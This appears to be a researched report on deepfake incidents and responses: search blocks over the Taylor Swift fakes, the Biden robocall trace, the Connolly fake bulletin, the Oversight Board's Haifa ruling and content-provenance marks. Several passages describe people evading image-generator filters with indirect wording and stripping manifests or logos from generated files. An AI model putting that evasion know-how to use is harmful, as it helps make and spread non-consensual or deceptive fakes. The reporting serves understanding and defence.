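The block also hid a lot of lawful material. On Sunday 28 January, Swift was on the field after the game that sent the Kansas City Chiefs, her boyfriend's team, to the Super Bowl. Anyone who searched for her name on X that day to read about it would probably have got an error, as would anyone looking for news about the deepfakes or the fans' campaign against them.

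X could have reduced the confusion by explaining the block to users. Its message, "Something went wrong. Try reloading", sounded like a technical fault. Joe Benarroch, X's head of business operations, told journalists that the block was temporary and deliberate, but most users would not have seen that. By 29 January, viral posts were claiming that Musk had blocked the searches to hide an old picture of Swift supporting Joe Biden, which Snopes rejected as false.

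Meta chose a narrower restriction than X. Threads and Instagram returned no results for "Taylor Swift AI", but according to CTV News, searching for her name on Instagram didn't produce an error like the one on X. Meta told users that the blocked phrase was sometimes associated with "dangerous organizations and individuals", which was an odd description but let them know the restriction was intentional. But both apps still suggested the phrase to people who had typed only "Taylor".

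### A stopgap with side effects

Decker argued for the block as a stopgap, saying that when a company doesn't know where all the copies of something are, the simplest thing it can do is "limit people's ability to search for it". The block takes effect before moderators have found or judged any posts, so it can give them time to remove posts, which is slower. Benarroch justified the block in the same way.

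The search error appeared about three days after the images went viral, which was late, since most posts get nearly all their views within a day. The block could still have reduced views of later copies, particularly among people who had read about the images in the news and were curious. Popular Science wrote that the flood of images slowed only after X blocked the searches, but it gave no figures. X was also deleting posts and suspending accounts, and public interest in a scandal tends to fade within a week. Separating these effects would require X's data on searches and views.

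A search block can probably stop people who are only curious and give up when they see an error, but people who want the images badly enough to add quotation marks to the name will still find them. In a case with tens of millions of views, there are likely to be far more curious people than determined ones, so the block may be more useful than its loopholes suggest.

Blocking searches for a person's name hides the victim along with the fakes. Two days of this does a singer little harm, but it would seriously hurt a candidate in the last week of an election campaign. Opponents could trigger a block by flooding a platform with fakes of the candidate, and a company that blocks names automatically would let anyone do this.

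Blocking only "Taylor Swift AI" would have avoided most of this harm. It would have stopped searches for the phrase that X's trending list had been promoting, and few people other than those looking for news of the incident would have had another reason to search for it that week. X seems to have adopted this approach by 30 January, when searches for her name worked again but the longer phrase still did not. Starting with this block would have been better, especially if X had also applied it to the Media tab and removed the phrase from its trending list.

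### Microsoft's part

The images may well have come from Microsoft Designer, a free tool that makes pictures from written descriptions, but the public evidence doesn't prove it. 404 Media reported on 25 January that members of the Telegram group were using a Microsoft generator. Graphika found that the 4chan thread encouraged people to evade the safeguards of several tools, including Designer, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator and OpenAI's DALL-E. Neither finding ties a particular viral image to a particular tool. Reality Defender was 90% confident that a diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, had made the images, but it didn't try to work out which one, according to NewsNation's *Deepfake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on social media*.

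OpenAI and Microsoft both disputed that their safeguards had failed. OpenAI said nobody had made the images with ChatGPT or through its API, according to CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*. The images could still have come from Microsoft's Designer, which runs on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model, as VentureBeat noted. Microsoft said it could not reproduce the images and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters for explicit content. It strengthened its text filters anyway, Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes* reported.

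Microsoft seems to have moved faster than X did with its search block. Platformer wrote that Microsoft blocked the relevant keywords within a few hours of the story gaining attention. On Friday 26 January, a spokesperson told 404 Media that the company was investigating and taking "appropriate action", and that people who repeatedly broke its rules could lose access. Early the following week, 404 Media confirmed in *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* that indirect wording which had previously got past the filters no longer worked. It is unclear whether Microsoft made one round of changes or two.

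The changes could prevent only new pictures made with Microsoft's own tools. 4chan users were still asking for Swift deepfakes on 30 January, according to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*. Cristina López G., an analyst at Graphika, said these users treated every new restriction as another obstacle to defeat. Providers therefore have to keep testing their filters after the news coverage stops. In VentureBeat's report, Neil Turkewitz, a former music industry executive, worried that filters that protect celebrities may do little for people whose names the provider has never thought to include.

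Blocking words in an image generator has much the same weakness as blocking them in a search box. In March 2024, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about disturbing pictures from another of the company's tools, Copilot Designer. The Decoder (2024) reported that Microsoft then blocked prompts including "pro choice" and "pro life". Those phrases had reportedly led to some of the pictures, but they also have many harmless uses, and people could presumably get similar pictures with other words.

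The public record shows X, Meta and Microsoft each acting separately. Reports from The New York Times, The Verge and the Associated Press mention no shared hash list, joint alert or exchange of evidence between the companies, and no involvement by a hash service such as StopNCII, though the companies may have been in touch privately. Sharing evidence could have helped, because X had the viral files and Microsoft might have had records that could show whether Designer had made them. A match would have identified the accounts responsible and perhaps other pictures that hadn't yet spread.

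### Evidence from other search restrictions

Instagram's search block is the best-measured long-running example. In 2012 Instagram stopped returning results for some hashtags that people used to promote eating disorders, and attached warnings to others. Users could still put the blocked tags on their posts. In *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor and colleagues (2016) studied how the pro-eating-disorder community responded, using 2.5 million of its posts from 2011 to 2014.

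People largely stopped using the blocked tags but replaced them with altered spellings. The 17 restricted tags had an average of 40 variants each, and one had 107, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016). The spellings grew more complex over time. Posts with the new tags received 15 to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals, and more often discussed self-harm, isolation and suicide.

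The evidence is weaker for the further claim in Georgia Tech's headline that the bans made things worse. The people who learned the new spellings were probably the most committed members of the community, and they might have posted more extreme material and attracted more replies even without a ban. Likes and comments also come only from people who found the posts, so they don't measure how many teenagers searched for an original tag, saw nothing and stopped there. To find out, researchers would need Instagram's search records, or a similar community that Instagram had left alone.

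A later paper, *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018), reports that some users took evasion further by dropping hashtags and other written clues altogether, which leaves a word filter nothing to match.

These findings apply only partly to the Swift case. People in the eating disorder community wanted to find one another for years, so they had reason to invent and learn a new vocabulary. Most people who searched for the Swift images were probably curious for a day or two. The Instagram results are therefore a good reason not to expect an indefinite search block to keep working, but they are much weaker evidence against a short one. X's block let some searches through simply because it had never covered some obvious forms of the query.

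Other platforms have hidden useful information by blocking search terms. In 2023, Meta deliberately blocked Threads searches for "coronavirus" and several sexual terms, Fortune (2023) reported. Meta said it would restore the terms once it was confident in the quality of the results. TikTok mistakenly blocked searches for "WGA", the initials of the Writers Guild of America, during the union's strike. It had been trying to filter a slogan of the QAnon conspiracy theory whose abbreviation ends in the same three letters, according to eMarketer's *Threads and TikTok struggle to block misinformation and conspiracies*.

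### Demoting results instead of refusing the query

A search engine can also answer the query and rank harmful results lower. A block is simpler because the company only has to choose which words to refuse, but it hides every result for those words, including lawful pages. Demotion keeps lawful pages available, though the company has to judge the results themselves, which takes more work and better software. Demotion can also be harder to evade by changing the spelling, because a harmful page ranks lower whichever words people search for. After the Christchurch attack in 2019, YouTube also temporarily stopped users from filtering search results by upload date.

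Google responded to explicit deepfakes in 2024 by changing its search rankings. For searches that combined a person's name with a request for such images, it tried to put news articles and other non-explicit pages at the top. It also lowered the ranking of sites from which it had removed many fake explicit images. That July, Google reported that its changes had reduced exposure to explicit image results on these searches by more than 70%.

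That is a large effect, particularly since the people searching wanted the images. But the figure comes from Google, which did not explain how it measured exposure or which period it used for comparison. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Search Algorithm Updates Around Deepfakes* provides some outside support, using Semrush's estimates of how prominently the deepfake site MrDeepFakes appeared in search results. The site's visibility had fallen by 11% between April and May 2024, and later by roughly 40%. These estimates cover only one site and include all searches in which it appeared, not just those for named people, so they are compatible with Google's figure but do not confirm it.

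Demotion probably works best for someone like Swift, because Google can fill the first page with news about her. A search for a local councillor or a schoolgirl may turn up very little to push a fake down, so removal matters more for them. Google accepts requests to remove both the images themselves and pages that wrongly connect a person's name with sexual content.

Ranking sites by their past removals also has a limit, because new sites have no record. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined three other websites after MrDeepFakes closed and Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and found that deepfake pornography persisted. If people keep making these images elsewhere, search engines must identify each new host before demoting it. The study also notes that the fakes increasingly target private individuals, often at the victim's school or workplace.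 Classmates can send such pictures to one another directly, which changes to search results would not affect.

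## Election deepfakes in New Hampshire and Ireland

A fake about an election needs to be corrected before the polls close, because people can't vote or change their vote afterwards. In January 2024, a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. In October 2025, a fake news bulletin told Irish voters that Catherine Connolly, the favourite in their presidential election, had withdrawn. Each fake appeared two or three days before the vote. Facebook and YouTube could remove the Irish video from their platforms, but the Biden recording went out by telephone, so there was no post to take down.

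### An hour of phone calls

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone companies, later obtained emails, texts and call records from the people involved. Its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) gives the sequence of events.

On Saturday 20 January, a political consultant named Steve Kramer emailed a script to a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician made the recording with voice-cloning software from ElevenLabs and sent back two versions about 75 minutes later. He received $150 for it.

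Kramer passed the recording to Voice Broadcasting, which plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, and asked it to start calling at 6:15 p.m. on Sunday. The company placed 9,581 calls, the last at 7:12 p.m. The voice used one of Biden's favourite words, "malarkey", and urged listeners to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that they could vote only once that year. Kramer also falsified the caller ID to show a number belonging to a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was leading a campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot.

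This choice of number exposed the robocalls quickly. One recipient phoned the former chair at about 6:17 p.m., and the former chair had received ten more calls by about 8 p.m. By then Voice Broadcasting had finished sending the robocalls. The former chair reported them to the state attorney general's office at 9:11 on Monday morning, 14 hours after the last one was sent.

Responders could do little except warn people before Tuesday. News organisations covered the calls almost immediately, and the White House confirmed on Monday that the recording was fake. The former chair spent Sunday evening and all of Monday trying to correct the message.

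### Tracing the recording and the calls

The software that made the voice and the companies that carried the calls each offered a way to find out who was responsible.

The first public evidence about the software came from Pindrop, a company that sells tools for detecting voice fraud. Balasubramaniyan (2024), in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, describes how it analysed a 39-second recording:

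1. The software removed silence and noise, then reduced the audio to telephone quality.
2. It cut the audio into 155 segments of a quarter of a second and scored each one from 0 (synthetic) to 1 (authentic). After the first two seconds the score dropped below the threshold of 0.3 and stayed there.
3. It converted the traces that speech generators leave in audio into a numerical summary, which Pindrop calls a "fakeprint".
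4. It compared this summary with data from 122 speech generators, and found a 99% likelihood that the recording came from ElevenLabs or a system with similar components.

Pindrop then tried ElevenLabs' own public detector, which gave an 84% probability that the audio was made with ElevenLabs' tools. Pindrop had a commercial reason to publicise a confident result, and its method can only identify generators it already covers. The magician later confirmed that Pindrop was right in this case.

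Audio analysis can identify the tool that made a recording but not the person who used it. ElevenLabs could identify the user because its customers have accounts. According to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024), an unnamed person familiar with the matter said that the company had traced the recording to a user and suspended the account. The suspension came within a week of the magician making the recording, which is fast, but days after the calls had ended.

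Investigators reached Kramer by the other route. The New Hampshire attorney general's office asked the Industry Traceback Group, the telephone industry's official body for tracing illegal calls, to find where the calls had started. The table combines both routes.

| Date in 2024 | What the evidence linked | Where it came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 January | The recording to ElevenLabs | Pindrop's audio analysis |
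| By 27 January | The recording to a user's account | ElevenLabs |
| 31 January | The calls to Lingo Telecom, and Lingo to its customer Life Corporation | Industry Traceback Group |
| 7 February | Life to Voice Broadcasting, and Voice Broadcasting to Kramer | Life's reply to a subpoena |
| 23 February | The magician to Kramer | The magician's interview with NBC News |

Investigators could trace the calls, although Kramer had told the magician that disguising the number made this impossible. A false caller ID changes what the recipient sees, but each company on the route still knows which customer or carrier handed it the call. Investigators can work backwards one company at a time, and use subpoenas if a company won't answer. The dates of the documents the FCC cites suggest that it had Kramer's name by about 7 February, more than two weeks before the magician spoke publicly.

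Investigators had no comparable procedure for tracing the cloned voice. On 6 February, ten days after the news of the account suspension, the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) named Life Corporation as the source of the calls, but the office could not confirm that the recording came from ElevenLabs. The FCC's September order still relied on Pindrop's analysis and NBC's interview for that point, not on records from ElevenLabs. The company may have helped investigators privately. But if it had the magician's name in January and nobody asked for it, or it didn't offer it, investigators missed a faster way to trace the recording.

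It was also lucky that the magician used a commercial service, since there would have been no account to find if he had used an open-weight model. The telephone companies would have had the same records either way.

Those companies could also stop further calls. Lingo suspended service to Life after learning of the investigation. On 6 February, the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls, and told other phone companies that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if it did not deal with the problem within 48 hours. This was a much stronger threat than suspending one account, because a phone company can't stay in business if others won't connect its calls.

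### The penalties

On 8 February 2024, the FCC ruled that the existing restrictions on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. The ruling came 18 days after the calls, which is fast for a regulator, but it played no direct part in punishing Kramer. The FCC fined him for falsifying the caller ID with intent to defraud and cause harm, which would have been illegal even if he had hired a human impressionist. It did not accuse Kramer or Lingo of breaking the robocall law, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for AI-based deepfake robocalls* (2024).

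The FCC adopted the $6 million fine on 26 September 2024. It verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. Lingo had settled in August for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more thoroughly.

A jury acquitted Kramer on 13 June 2025 of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He admitted organising the calls but said he had meant them as a warning about AI. According to Insurance Journal (2025), he also argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the national party had not approved the primary's date, making the vote a meaningless straw poll. It is unclear whether either argument persuaded the jury.

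The League of Women Voters, a voting-rights group, and three voters had more success in a civil case. Life and Voice Broadcasting agreed to a court-approved settlement in May 2025, according to the League's *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens*. Kramer never appeared. On 21 November, almost two years after the calls, the judge ordered him to pay the three voters $7,500 each and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. Kramer said he would pay neither the damages nor the FCC's fine, although the company that carried the calls had accepted a penalty.

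### The Munich accord

On 16 February 2024, less than four weeks after the calls, 20 technology companies signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections at the Munich Security Conference. The signatories included model providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and ElevenLabs, platforms such as TikTok, Snap and X, and companies that are both, such as Google and Meta. No telephone companies signed, so the accord covered the tool used to make the Biden recording but not the telephone network that carried it.

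The accord covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake what candidates or election officials say and do, or that mislead people about when, where and how to vote. Four of the signatories' eight commitments concern the content itself: to develop tools such as watermarks and detectors, assess the risks of their own models, try to detect deceptive content on their platforms, and respond to it appropriately. The other four are to cooperate across the industry, tell the public about their policies, work with civil society and academics, and support public education.

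The commitment to cooperate matters most for a fast-moving incident, but its wording is weak. Companies agreed to share good practice and to explore ways of sharing tools and technical signals about deceptive content. GIFCT's members, by comparison, have a working database, rules for what goes into it and a procedure for activating it. The accord did not require ElevenLabs to warn platforms about a cloned voice, or a platform to send a suspicious file to the company whose model might have made it. It also included no deadline, outside audit or penalty.

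That September, outside researchers Frances-Wright and Meyer (2024) reported in *Platforms fail to label and remove AI-generated and manipulated election content* that platforms were leaving up even widely debunked election fakes without suitable labels, despite public commitments from Meta, TikTok and YouTube. Some of these posts had millions of views. This is good evidence that enforcement was patchy, but it can't show what share of fakes the platforms caught, because researchers looking for surviving posts won't see the ones already removed.

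The accord's title limits it to elections in 2024, so it made no promises about Ireland's the following year.

### Connolly's false withdrawal

On the evening of Tuesday 21 October 2025, an account called RTÉ News AI posted a video that imitated a bulletin from RTÉ, Ireland's national broadcaster. An AI-generated version of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that Connolly had quit, and a fake Connolly confirmed it in front of a fake crowd. A fake political correspondent then said that Friday's election was cancelled and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president automatically.

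The video stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). Reports differ on how many people watched it.

| Platform | Reported views | Removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | Almost 30,000, with nearly 200 shares (The Irish Times); more than 160,000 (The Journal) | Wednesday 22 October; Meta also removed the account |
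| YouTube | Far fewer than on Facebook (The Journal) | Later on Wednesday; YouTube also closed the channel |
| X | Tens of thousands (Irish Examiner) | Unclear |

The higher Facebook figure comes from The Journal's *Convincing AI-generated videos and images are flooding social media*, and the estimate for X comes from the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'*. RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election* reported that similar videos were still on YouTube on Wednesday morning, after Meta had acted.

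At least two organisations alerted Meta. The Electoral Commission, which oversees Irish elections, told RTÉ that it learned of the video on Tuesday evening and immediately asked for an urgent review through channels it had already agreed with the platforms. The Irish Times reported that Meta removed the account after the Irish Independent newspaper contacted the company. It isn't clear which alert led to the removal.

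Art O'Leary, the head of the Electoral Commission, told a parliamentary committee in November that his office had caught the video "within minutes of it appearing online", as RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'* reported. He said the system had worked with Meta. But if the Commission reported the video within minutes, nearly all of the almost 12 hours it stayed up came after notice, which would make Meta's handling look worse than O'Leary suggested. Much of the delay was overnight, which probably limited the audience. If someone had posted the same video when the polls opened at 7 a.m. on Friday, a 12-hour delay would have kept it online until 7 p.m.

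The platforms also had earlier chances to act. On 17 October, the same page had posted a fake bulletin with false results from count centres, claiming that 56% of ballots were spoiled. Its YouTube channel seems to have been active since early September. YouTube eventually closed the channel under its impersonation rule, which it could have applied to the earlier videos. The page described itself as "NOT The Real RTE News!", which was an argument for leaving it alone, but people who saw the clips in their feeds might never have seen that description.

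The Journal noticed a small, faint "Veo" in the corner of the 17 October video. Veo is Google's video generator, so Google may have been both the model provider and, through YouTube, one of the platforms. A visible mark like this identifies the tool immediately, without the kind of analysis Pindrop needed, though anyone can crop it out. If the mark was genuine, Google could have looked for the account that generated the video as well as the channel that posted it. YouTube's public statement mentioned only the channel.

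Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had a more limited role. It asked Meta what the company had done and reminded it of its duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to reduce risks to elections. Its executive chairperson, Jeremy Godfrey, told the committee that the regulator's job was to establish whether platforms had acted appropriately, not to request removal. A month after the video appeared, the regulator was still trying to establish this, and any enforcement would be up to the European Commission. A lawsuit would also have been difficult. The Law Society of Ireland's *Connolly deepfake ‘highlights gap in law’* (2025) quotes an intellectual property lawyer, Jane Bourke, who said that meaningful action over such videos was "a challenge" under Irish law.

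### The EU's rapid response system

Throughout the campaign, approved monitoring groups could also send urgent reports to platforms through a separate channel, the Rapid Response System. The companies and organisations that signed the EU's voluntary Code of Conduct on Disinformation set up this temporary system around elections. The system began with the European Parliament elections in June 2024, and signatories had used it in France, Romania, Germany, Poland, Portugal and the Czech Republic before Ireland.

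O'Brien and Culloty (2026), in *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?*, describe in unusual detail how the reporting worked. They belong to EDMO Ireland, the Irish branch of an EU-funded network that studies disinformation. EDMO Ireland's monitors looked for election content that seemed to break a platform's own rules, checked it against those rules, and reported it to Meta, TikTok, YouTube or LinkedIn. Each company then decided what to do and had no obligation to act. X did not take part because it had left the Code in 2023.

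Over about five weeks, EDMO Ireland reported 177 items, and the platforms acted on 87 of them (49%). Forty-nine of the items were photographs or videos of ballots, which are illegal to share in Ireland while polls are open, and the platforms removed or blocked all of these. They acted on 30% of the remaining items.

| Platform | All reports acted on | Excluding illegal ballot images | AI-generated content only |
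| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok | 27 of 50 | 20 of 43 | 5 of 10 |
| YouTube | 14 of 29 | 13 of 28 | 8 of 9 |
| Instagram | 22 of 37 | 2 of 17 | 0 of 3 |
| Facebook | 24 of 54 | 3 of 33 | 0 of 2 |
| LinkedIn | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 2 |

Instagram had the best overall rate of the five platforms, but almost all of its actions were against ballot images. Platforms evidently could respond quickly when the law left them no room for judgement. When a report depended on their own rules about misleading voters, they usually declined to act and often couldn't explain why. TikTok removed only one of five posts that made the same false claim about the government banning candidates.

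YouTube's good result on AI-generated content also needs qualifying, because for seven of the nine items it only added a label. The label isn't part of the video file, so it disappears when someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere.

Average response times were about 6 hours for TikTok, 8 for Meta and 20 for LinkedIn. These averages count refusals as responses, and some items stayed online for days.

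The system probably played only a small part in removing the Connolly video. YouTube closed the channel quickly after receiving a report, but Facebook, where the video had most of its reported views, acted on none of the AI-generated items that EDMO Ireland sent. Meta seems to have removed the video in response to the Electoral Commission or the press. EDMO's partners also used ordinary reporting channels for the most urgent content, which suggests they didn't think the special channel was always the fastest.

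Others object that these arrangements give officials too much influence. Gript, a conservative Irish news site, reported on a US congressional panel that accused the European Commission and Coimisiún na Meán of asking platforms to cooperate with "left-wing NGOs and biased fact-checkers" before Irish elections. The platforms rejected 72 of the 85 reports of election disinformation, which makes it hard to believe that they felt compelled to obey. But the Commission organises the meetings between monitors and platforms and can fine the platforms. Publishing each report and decision after the election would help outsiders judge whether the reports favoured one side.

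### Did the fakes affect the vote?

There is little sign that either fake changed a result. Kramer pointed out in an interview described by Fortune (2024) that Biden won New Hampshire easily as a write-in candidate. Connolly led Humphreys by 38% to 20% in a poll published the week before the fake appeared, and she won. In a report covered by RTÉ, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and the Hope and Courage Collective, a civil society group, described most of the AI content in the Irish campaign as low quality but singled out the Connolly video as "highly convincing".

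A wide margin is weak evidence that nobody was deceived, though. Some of the people Kramer called may have stayed at home and so lost their vote, whether or not Biden needed it. The same number of lost votes could decide a close local race. Both fakes were also easier to respond to because the targets were famous, journalists noticed quickly, and at least a day remained to correct the record.

Removing a deepfake may not end its effect either. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) describes a fake of Mark Carney that first appeared just before Canada's 2025 election. The video carried an AI label, fact-checkers debunked it and it eventually came down, yet influencers on TikTok kept repeating its claims. In The Irish Times' *AI-produced material online threatens to ‘erode the foundations of democratic life’* (2026), Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher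 at Trinity College Dublin, cites the Connolly video as a "high-stakes" example of a technology that damages democracy by weakening trust in what people see. This harm is plausible, but it would build up over many incidents, so an election result is a poor way to detect it.

Researchers could measure the direct effect of the New Hampshire call by comparing turnout among people who received it with turnout among similar Democrats who didn't. Such a comparison is rarely possible because social media views are mostly anonymous, but Kramer supplied a list of named voters, the phone companies logged the calls, and the state records who votes in each election. Researchers would need the call list, which is among the records that Life gave the FCC.

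## The fake Haifa video and other AI-generated footage in wars and attacks

A fake video of a bombed street usually shows nobody who can deny it, whereas Catherine Connolly could go on camera and tell voters that she was still a candidate. Reporters may not reach the street for days. People also want footage most at the start of a war, when little trustworthy footage is available. During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, three AI-generated videos got more than 100 million views, according to BBC figures cited in the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*.

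The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. It can overturn those decisions, but Meta is free to reject its advice on policy. Its ruling of 10 March 2026 concerned a much less popular fake than those three, but the case is unusually informative because Meta had to answer detailed questions about how it handled the post.

### Nine reports and no review

On 15 June 2025, two days after Israel began its air strikes, a user in the Philippines posted a 23-second AI-generated video to a Facebook page that had 161,000 followers and posed as a news source. The video showed wrecked buildings and smoke, with the words "Live now – Haifa Towards Down" across the picture. Missiles were in fact falling on Haifa, a city in northern Israel, around that time. But white birds in the video flew unrealistically, and several commenters pointed out that it was fake. The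 news agency AFP, which also fact-checks, reached the same conclusion about a very similar video that had started on TikTok. The Facebook post still passed 700,000 views.

Six users reported the post a total of nine times, but Meta's automated systems never gave it enough priority for a person to look at it. A classifier (software that picks out likely misinformation) queued it for outside fact-checkers on the day it appeared, but none of them reviewed it.

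One of the users then appealed to the Board, complaining about "terrorism acts", so this user may not have known that the video was fake. The Board took up the case on 18 November, five months after the post appeared. According to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025), the company had left the video up because it did not break the misinformation policy. When the Board asked who was behind the page, Meta investigated and found that the people running it had misrepresented their identity and artificially inflated engagement. Meta then disabled three accounts, which removed the page and the video.

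| Step | What happened | Meta's explanation | The Board's view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User reports | Nine reports, no human review | Automated systems did not prioritise the post | Meta should have escalated it, given the reports, the views and the classifier's warning |
| Fact-checking | Same-day referral, no rating | Referrals exceed what fact-checkers can review | Fact-checkers need enough resources and guidance on prioritising conflicts |
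| Copying AFP's rating | The rating did not reach this post | Ratings extend only to identical and near-identical posts | A broader rule could have reduced the video's spread |
| Labelling | No label | The uploader disclosed nothing and nobody escalated the post; by November it was too late for a label to matter | Meta should have applied its "High Risk AI" label |
| Removal | The post stayed up | No expert partner had warned of physical harm | The rules did not require removal, but Meta should assess harm itself |
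| Accounts | No action until the Board asked | None in the decision | Meta's extra crisis resources should have uncovered the abuse |

The classifier flagged the video on the first day, but the response then failed because nobody was responsible for making sure that someone looked at it. Meta first acted more than five months later, when the video had presumably long since received most of its views.

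The narrow rule for copying ratings seems the easiest of these failures to fix. When a fact-checker rates a video as false, Meta can reduce its distribution and extend the rating to close copies, so AFP's rating could have slowed the Facebook post without anyone reviewing the post. The Board suspects that the rating wasn't copied because the text across the picture made the post slightly too different. A looser rule could also catch news reports that show the clip to debunk it. Meta could reduce that risk by copying ratings automatically only to close matches, and using looser matches to move posts to the front of the fact-checkers' queue.

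Labelling depended on uploaders and Meta's in-house policy teams, and both were unlikely to act. Meta could detect AI markers automatically only in still images, so a video normally got the ordinary "AI Info" label only if the uploader disclosed the use of AI, which someone running a fake news page has no reason to do. Only the policy teams can apply the stronger "High Risk AI" label, which is for content that is particularly likely to deceive the public about something important, and they did not see the post until the Board chose the case. Weeks after the original post, the Board's researchers found several versions of the video on Meta's platforms, all without labels.

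Even so, the lack of a label probably mattered less than the lack of a fact-check. Meta's label doesn't lower a post's ranking, although users who try to reshare the post may see a warning. That warning, like Community Notes on X, probably limits reposts more than views. A "false" rating would have both added a label and reduced the post's distribution.

All this happened while Meta's emergency procedure, the Crisis Policy Protocol, was active. It had covered Israel since October 2023, and Meta added Iran when the war began. The protocol gives Meta's teams extra measures to choose from, but it did not change the models or thresholds used for automated moderation in this war. Meta also declared the war a "Trending Event" to help fact-checkers find viral claims. Fact-checkers had published several fact-checks by the ceasefire, although Meta had none of its fact-checkers in Iran. Meta's protocol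 seems to have had no automatic step comparable to the hash sharing that GIFCT's procedure starts.

### Deception alone as a reason for removal

The Board agreed with Meta that the video could stay up. It judges Meta's decisions by Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedom of expression. Under that article, a restriction must be clear to the people it affects, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting others' rights, and be necessary and proportionate. The Board considers preventing violence or physical harm a legitimate aim, but not preventing people from being misled alone.

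The Board thought the video exaggerated an attack and probably distressed the people it fooled, but was unlikely to provoke violence between communities in Israel or influence the government's response. It therefore considered a label proportionate, but it objected to Meta's reasoning. Meta had concluded that the video was not dangerous enough to remove because no outside partner had flagged it, yet many of those partners had told the Board that Meta was becoming less responsive to their warnings.

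A rule against all misleading war footage would also require a platform to decide disputed facts during the fighting, often contradicting a government. In June 2025, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an Israeli strike on Tehran's Evin prison. Forensic analysts later concluded that the video was probably AI-generated, but Israel did attack the prison. Stockwell (2025) says in *Meta Oversight Board*, a comment submitted on the Haifa case, that the clip seemed to show a precise strike on the gates, but the real attack killed civilians. Removing the clip would have taken down a minister's public account of a real event, while leaving it up without a label let viewers believe the strike was less harmful to civilians than it was.

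Some Board members thought the test of imminent physical harm was too narrow. They argued that fakes can deprive people of the information they need to hold governments to account, so Meta should label fakes and also demote them or stop recommending them. Stockwell raises the more immediate danger that fake strike videos confuse civilians trying to find out where it is safe to go. That would be a strong argument for removing a fake evacuation notice, but it is weaker for the Haifa clip, which showed generic rubble and contained no directions about where to go.

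Acting against the accounts avoids most of this argument. Meta could have removed the page for misrepresenting who ran it and inflating its engagement, whatever its videos showed. The page was also eligible to earn money through Meta's Stars programme, and Meta could have withdrawn that incentive on the first day.

### Marks that travel with the file

Meta had to work out that the Haifa video was AI-generated, but the company whose model made it could have known from the start. If a model provider marks every file as its system generates it, every platform that receives a copy can read the mark. Unlike hash sharing, this doesn't require someone to find the fake first.

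The main standard for such marks is Content Credentials, developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. As Young and colleagues explain, it works roughly like this:

1. The generator attaches a record, called a manifest, to the file. The manifest lists how the file came about and any later edits.
2. The generator adds a digital signature. If someone tampers with the manifest, the signature breaks.
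3. A platform can read the manifest when a user uploads the file, check the signature and show viewers a label.

The signature proves who made the statement in the manifest, but not that the picture is truthful. The manifest is also easy to lose, because it is stored alongside the image data and software can save the image without it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports a quick test with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in which the download button preserved the manifest but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it.

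An invisible watermark is harder to lose than a manifest. The generator changes the picture or sound too slightly for people to notice, but a matching decoder can find the changes later. Young and colleagues recommend using both methods together. The watermark carries an identification number, so if someone strips the manifest, a platform can use the number to retrieve a stored copy.

Visible logos offer less protection because people can remove them. During the June 2025 war, people shared a fake video after cropping out the logo of Google's Veo generator, according to AAP's *Social media bombarded by fake AI videos of Israel-Iran conflict*. Free websites can erase Sora's logo even though it moves around the frame.

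It is unclear which tool made the Haifa video or whether the video ever carried a mark. A mark would not have helped much, because Meta's automatic labelling didn't cover video.

### How often platforms read the marks

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post generated a video with Sora in October 2025, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see. The test used only one video, but chance is unlikely to explain why all eight platforms removed the credentials.

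Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test that month. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

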